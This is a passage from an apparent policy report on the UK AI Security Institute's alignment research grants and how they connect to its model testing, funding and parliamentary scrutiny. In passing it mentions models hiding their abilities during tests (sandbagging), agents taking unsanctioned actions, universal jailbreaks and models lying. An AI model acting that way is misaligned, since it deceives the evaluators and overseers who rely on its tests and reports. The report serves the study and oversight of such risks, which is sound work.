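| Agents take actions that nobody sanctioned | Rules and incentives for agents (Yale, MIT); estimating the chance of rare failures (Alberta) |
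| Universal jailbreaks defeat safeguards | Stronger safeguards (a Challenge Fund priority) |
| Models with published weights are close behind closed ones | Preventing misuse of published weights (a Challenge Fund priority) |

The Tübingen project on models that recognise tests could also directly help the institute's testers. They face a closely related problem called sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Beaumont reports that the testers have been experimenting with ways to detect it.

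The last two rows are harder to assess because the institute hasn't published a list of Challenge Fund grantees. It may have funded good work on both problems or none.

The institute wrote its research questions before it had these test results, so the results did not inspire the grants. But by the end of 2026, some of the dangers that applicants had read about in 2025 as possibilities had been measured. Taylor and colleagues write that "Alignment is not solved". The grants were less than a year old, so this isn't evidence against them, but it does suggest that the research has to move quickly to be useful.

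### Where testers and grantees meet

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists the Alignment Project alongside the institute's testing, its work with developers and its cooperation with security agencies. On its website, AISI describes testing and research into solutions as separate jobs, with the research carried out both in-house and through grants. Together, these descriptions suggest a cycle in which testers find a problem, grantees solve it and testers check the solution. The public record documents some parts of that cycle much better than others.

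Staff time is the best-documented link between the grants and the institute. The institute's alignment researchers helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and it offers grantees an expert sponsor "to bounce ideas off" while they work. But it doesn't seem to have published an account of how a sponsor worked with a particular project. The closest thing is probably the Yale and MIT economists' acknowledgement of Jacob Pfau, which doesn't show that Pfau was their sponsor.

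Software also links the grants to the institute's own testing. The institute gives away Inspect, its testing software, and related tools such as ControlArena, which is for control experiments. Beaumont wrote that academics around the world use these tools, and in June 2026 AISI released more of the software behind its evaluations. If a grantee builds a new test in Inspect, the institute's staff can run it on an unreleased model without rewriting it. That should make grantees' work much easier to use, but there seems to be no public example of the institute running a grantee's test this way.

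The institute also uses tools from outside. Its staff simulated the exercises for GPT-6 Astra with a version of the program Petri that Meridian Labs publishes for use with Inspect. Nothing suggests that a grant paid for it.

The most important question is whether grantees' results affect the institute's tests or its advice to ministers. When it advertised the Challenge Fund, the AI Security Institute told applicants that their research "could be applied to real world model testing" and could support advice on policy. There appears to be no publicly documented case of either from any of the three programmes. The Turing Institute's study of disinformation included recommendations to the government, but that doesn't show that the government acted on them.

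The institute's own staff have much more visible influence. On 29 November 2026, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a letter, which the institute published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham read this passage to a committee of MPs within a day of receiving the letter. He then set out four principles for AI, including human control at every level and checks by independent experts, who might work inside AI companies.

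An academic with a grant would struggle to get a warning to the prime minister that quickly. Grantees can reach ministers through the institute, but only if its staff notice their results and pass them on.

### The access that grantees don't get

The institute's GPT-6 Astra test depended on access to the model before its release and to a version without some of the normal filters. Outside researchers rarely have either kind of access. The institute's staff also share data with Google DeepMind under a research partnership that, according to Beaumont, covers monitoring models' written reasoning.

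Grantees can get credits to use companies' models, but there doesn't seem to be a public case of a grantee receiving an unreleased model or one with its filters switched off. A grantee who wants to know whether a new model is harder to monitor than the last one normally has to wait until the company releases it, and then can't easily separate the model's own behaviour from the effect of the filters.

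Models with published weights reduce this disadvantage. A university team can run one on its own computers, remove its safeguards and look at its internal activity, which a company's API normally doesn't allow. If such models are only four to seven months behind, outsiders can study systems that aren't far from the leading ones. But the estimate applies only to cyber tasks, and a few months may matter a great deal when the properties researchers want to study change with each new model.

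Access can also come with limits on what an evaluator publishes. In the same exchange with Burnham, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A grantee who experiments on a public model doesn't need the company's permission to publish. The institute can't even be sure of seeing a new model before release, as the earlier dispute over access to American models showed.

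### Small beside the institute's budget

The three programmes include at most about £30 million of British public money. That figure assumes £4 million for the systemic grants, £5 million for the Challenge Fund, and the highest possible British share of the Alignment Project, £20.9 million. The true total is probably a good deal lower.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute £120 million, four times as much. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes this as additional money, so it would come on top of the institute's existing funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the wider package as a way to spread AI's benefits and help British AI firms grow, as well as to protect the country.

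The comparison is rough because the grants began in 2024 and some run into 2028, while the published descriptions don't make clear what period the £120 million covers. If it covers three years, that is £40 million a year, more than the three grant programmes would cost in total. There also seems to be no public figure for how much of it, if any, will pay for new grants.

The money may become harder to trace through official accounts because the government has reorganised the ministries involved. In September 2026 the House of Commons science committee addressed its letter about AI safety to Narayan as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In December the institute's website still described the institute as part of DSIT.

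### Should the institute do the work itself?

With that much new money, the institute could hire more researchers instead of paying outsiders. In-house researchers are clearly better placed for some work. A test of an unreleased model has to finish in the short time before release, whereas the Alignment Project announced its winners nearly seven months after it launched. Some results are also dangerous to share. If the institute finds a universal jailbreak for a model that knows a lot about biology, it has to tell the developer and keep the details from almost everyone else until there is a fix.

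But the institute can't hire everyone it needs. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that rigid promotion rules frustrate technical staff and that security clearance can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. The institute has found ways around some of these rules, including faster approval for some kinds of hiring. Still, a professor in Toronto who studies groups of AI agents is unlikely to move to London and join the civil service, and a grant pays for the professor to do that work in Toronto.

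Grants also let the institute fund conflicting ideas. An in-house team has to agree on a few priorities, and the institute's alignment researchers have put much of their effort into debate. Among the grantees, LawZero wants to build a system with as little agency as possible, while the economists accept that agents will have their own aims and try to limit the damage. One small team would struggle to run both projects properly, and nobody yet knows which approach will work.

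Grantees aren't very independent of the institute, which weakens the argument from independence. The institute wrote the questions, chose the shortlist and helped write the proposals, so a researcher who thought its whole approach to testing was mistaken might not have won a grant. Grantees do depend less than the institute on companies' goodwill for access to models, although some of the Alignment Project's money comes from those same companies.

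The best argument for grants is probably that they train people. The Tübingen project pays for five full-time researchers for two years, and some of them will presumably stay in the field and teach others. In-house staff gain experience too, but much of what they learn is confidential. Training people through grants takes time, however, and depends on further funding being available when their first grant ends. A young physicist deciding whether to specialise in alignment will reasonably care more about the next round than the last one. Uncertainty about a second round therefore weakens this argument for the first.

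Grants aren't the only way to pay outsiders. In *Assuring growth* (July 2024), the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, proposed using £10 million of the institute's budget as seed funding for companies that develop tools to check whether AI systems are safe and work as claimed. It also called for £50 million in "pull mechanisms", which pay only for results. For example, the government might offer £1 million for a lie detector that catches 95% of a model's lies in a secret set of conversations.

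With a prize like that, the government doesn't have to pick a winner in advance, and it pays nothing if everyone fails. Prizes work best when success is easy to measure, as it would be for the lie detector if the testers knew which statements were lies. Success in much of alignment is harder to measure, because nobody can yet write a test that only an aligned system would pass. A prize for passing a bad test would encourage people to build systems that merely look aligned. Prizes also don't pay salaries during the work, so they suit established companies better than academics with no other income.

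### The cost in staff time

The institute pays for its grants partly with its experts' attention. Suppose that each of the 101 shortlisted applicants took up one day of a sponsor's time in each of the four weeks, and that each of the 60 projects now takes half a day a month. The shortlist would have cost 404 working days, and the projects would cost another 360 in their first year. Adding about 71 days to read the first 800 forms, on the earlier assumption of two readers and 20 minutes each, makes 835 days, or nearly four people working for a year. (The time per applicant and per project is invented.)

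That isn't much for an organisation with over 100 technical staff. If each person costs £150,000 a year, it comes to about £570,000, or 2% of the £27 million, which is a low overhead by most funders' standards.

But cyber testers can't do the grant work, because applicants need advice from people who understand alignment. If the alignment team had ten members, the grants would take up nearly 40% of its time. The grants leave less time for the institute's own research, and the people best at helping grantees are likely to be the ones whose research the institute most needs.

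Testing also competes with the grants for staff. After the August incident, the AI Security Institute committed several teams to making its tests more secure, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It hasn't said that this took anyone away from the grants, but staff can postpone a monthly call with a grantee to deal with an emergency in testing.

The institute benefits from this time, because a sponsor who talks every month to an economist or a statistician learns things much sooner than they otherwise would, and may pick up a method for the institute's own tests. Whether that is worth 40% of a team's time depends on how often it happens, which is hard to judge without examples of grantees' results in use.

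### Parliament looked at the testing, not the grants

No audit or independent evaluation of any of the three programmes appears to be public. MPs took a close interest in the institute in late 2026, but mainly in its testing.

On 13 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began a long-term inquiry into AI. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of four AI companies then answered questions, including about how they work with the institute, and the institute appeared on the last panel.

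The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The report praises the institute's work as "invaluable", but warns that it has depended on companies' voluntary cooperation and on the institute's ability to attract talented people. It identifies ten gaps in how Britain manages AI risks, such as the lack of a legal power to obtain models for testing and of any duty to report serious incidents. None of the gaps concerns research grants, so if ministers closed them all, the institute's testers would have better access to models but its grantees would be in much the same position.

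An evaluation of the Alignment Project wouldn't be especially difficult to design. Besides the 60 winners, 41 shortlisted applicants had the same help from sponsors but received no grant. In two or three years, an evaluator could find out how many of the 41 did the research anyway, and how it compared with the winners' work. If most of them found other funding, the grants made less difference than they appear to. If most went back to their old subjects, the grants probably brought people into alignment who would not otherwise have worked on it.

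Comparing funded and unsuccessful applicants wouldn't be entirely fair, because the panel presumably preferred the better proposals. It would be fairer to compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff, whose proposals were similar in quality, although that might leave only about ten on each side. The evaluator would need the panel's scores and the names of the unsuccessful applicants, and probably only the institute and its partners have both.
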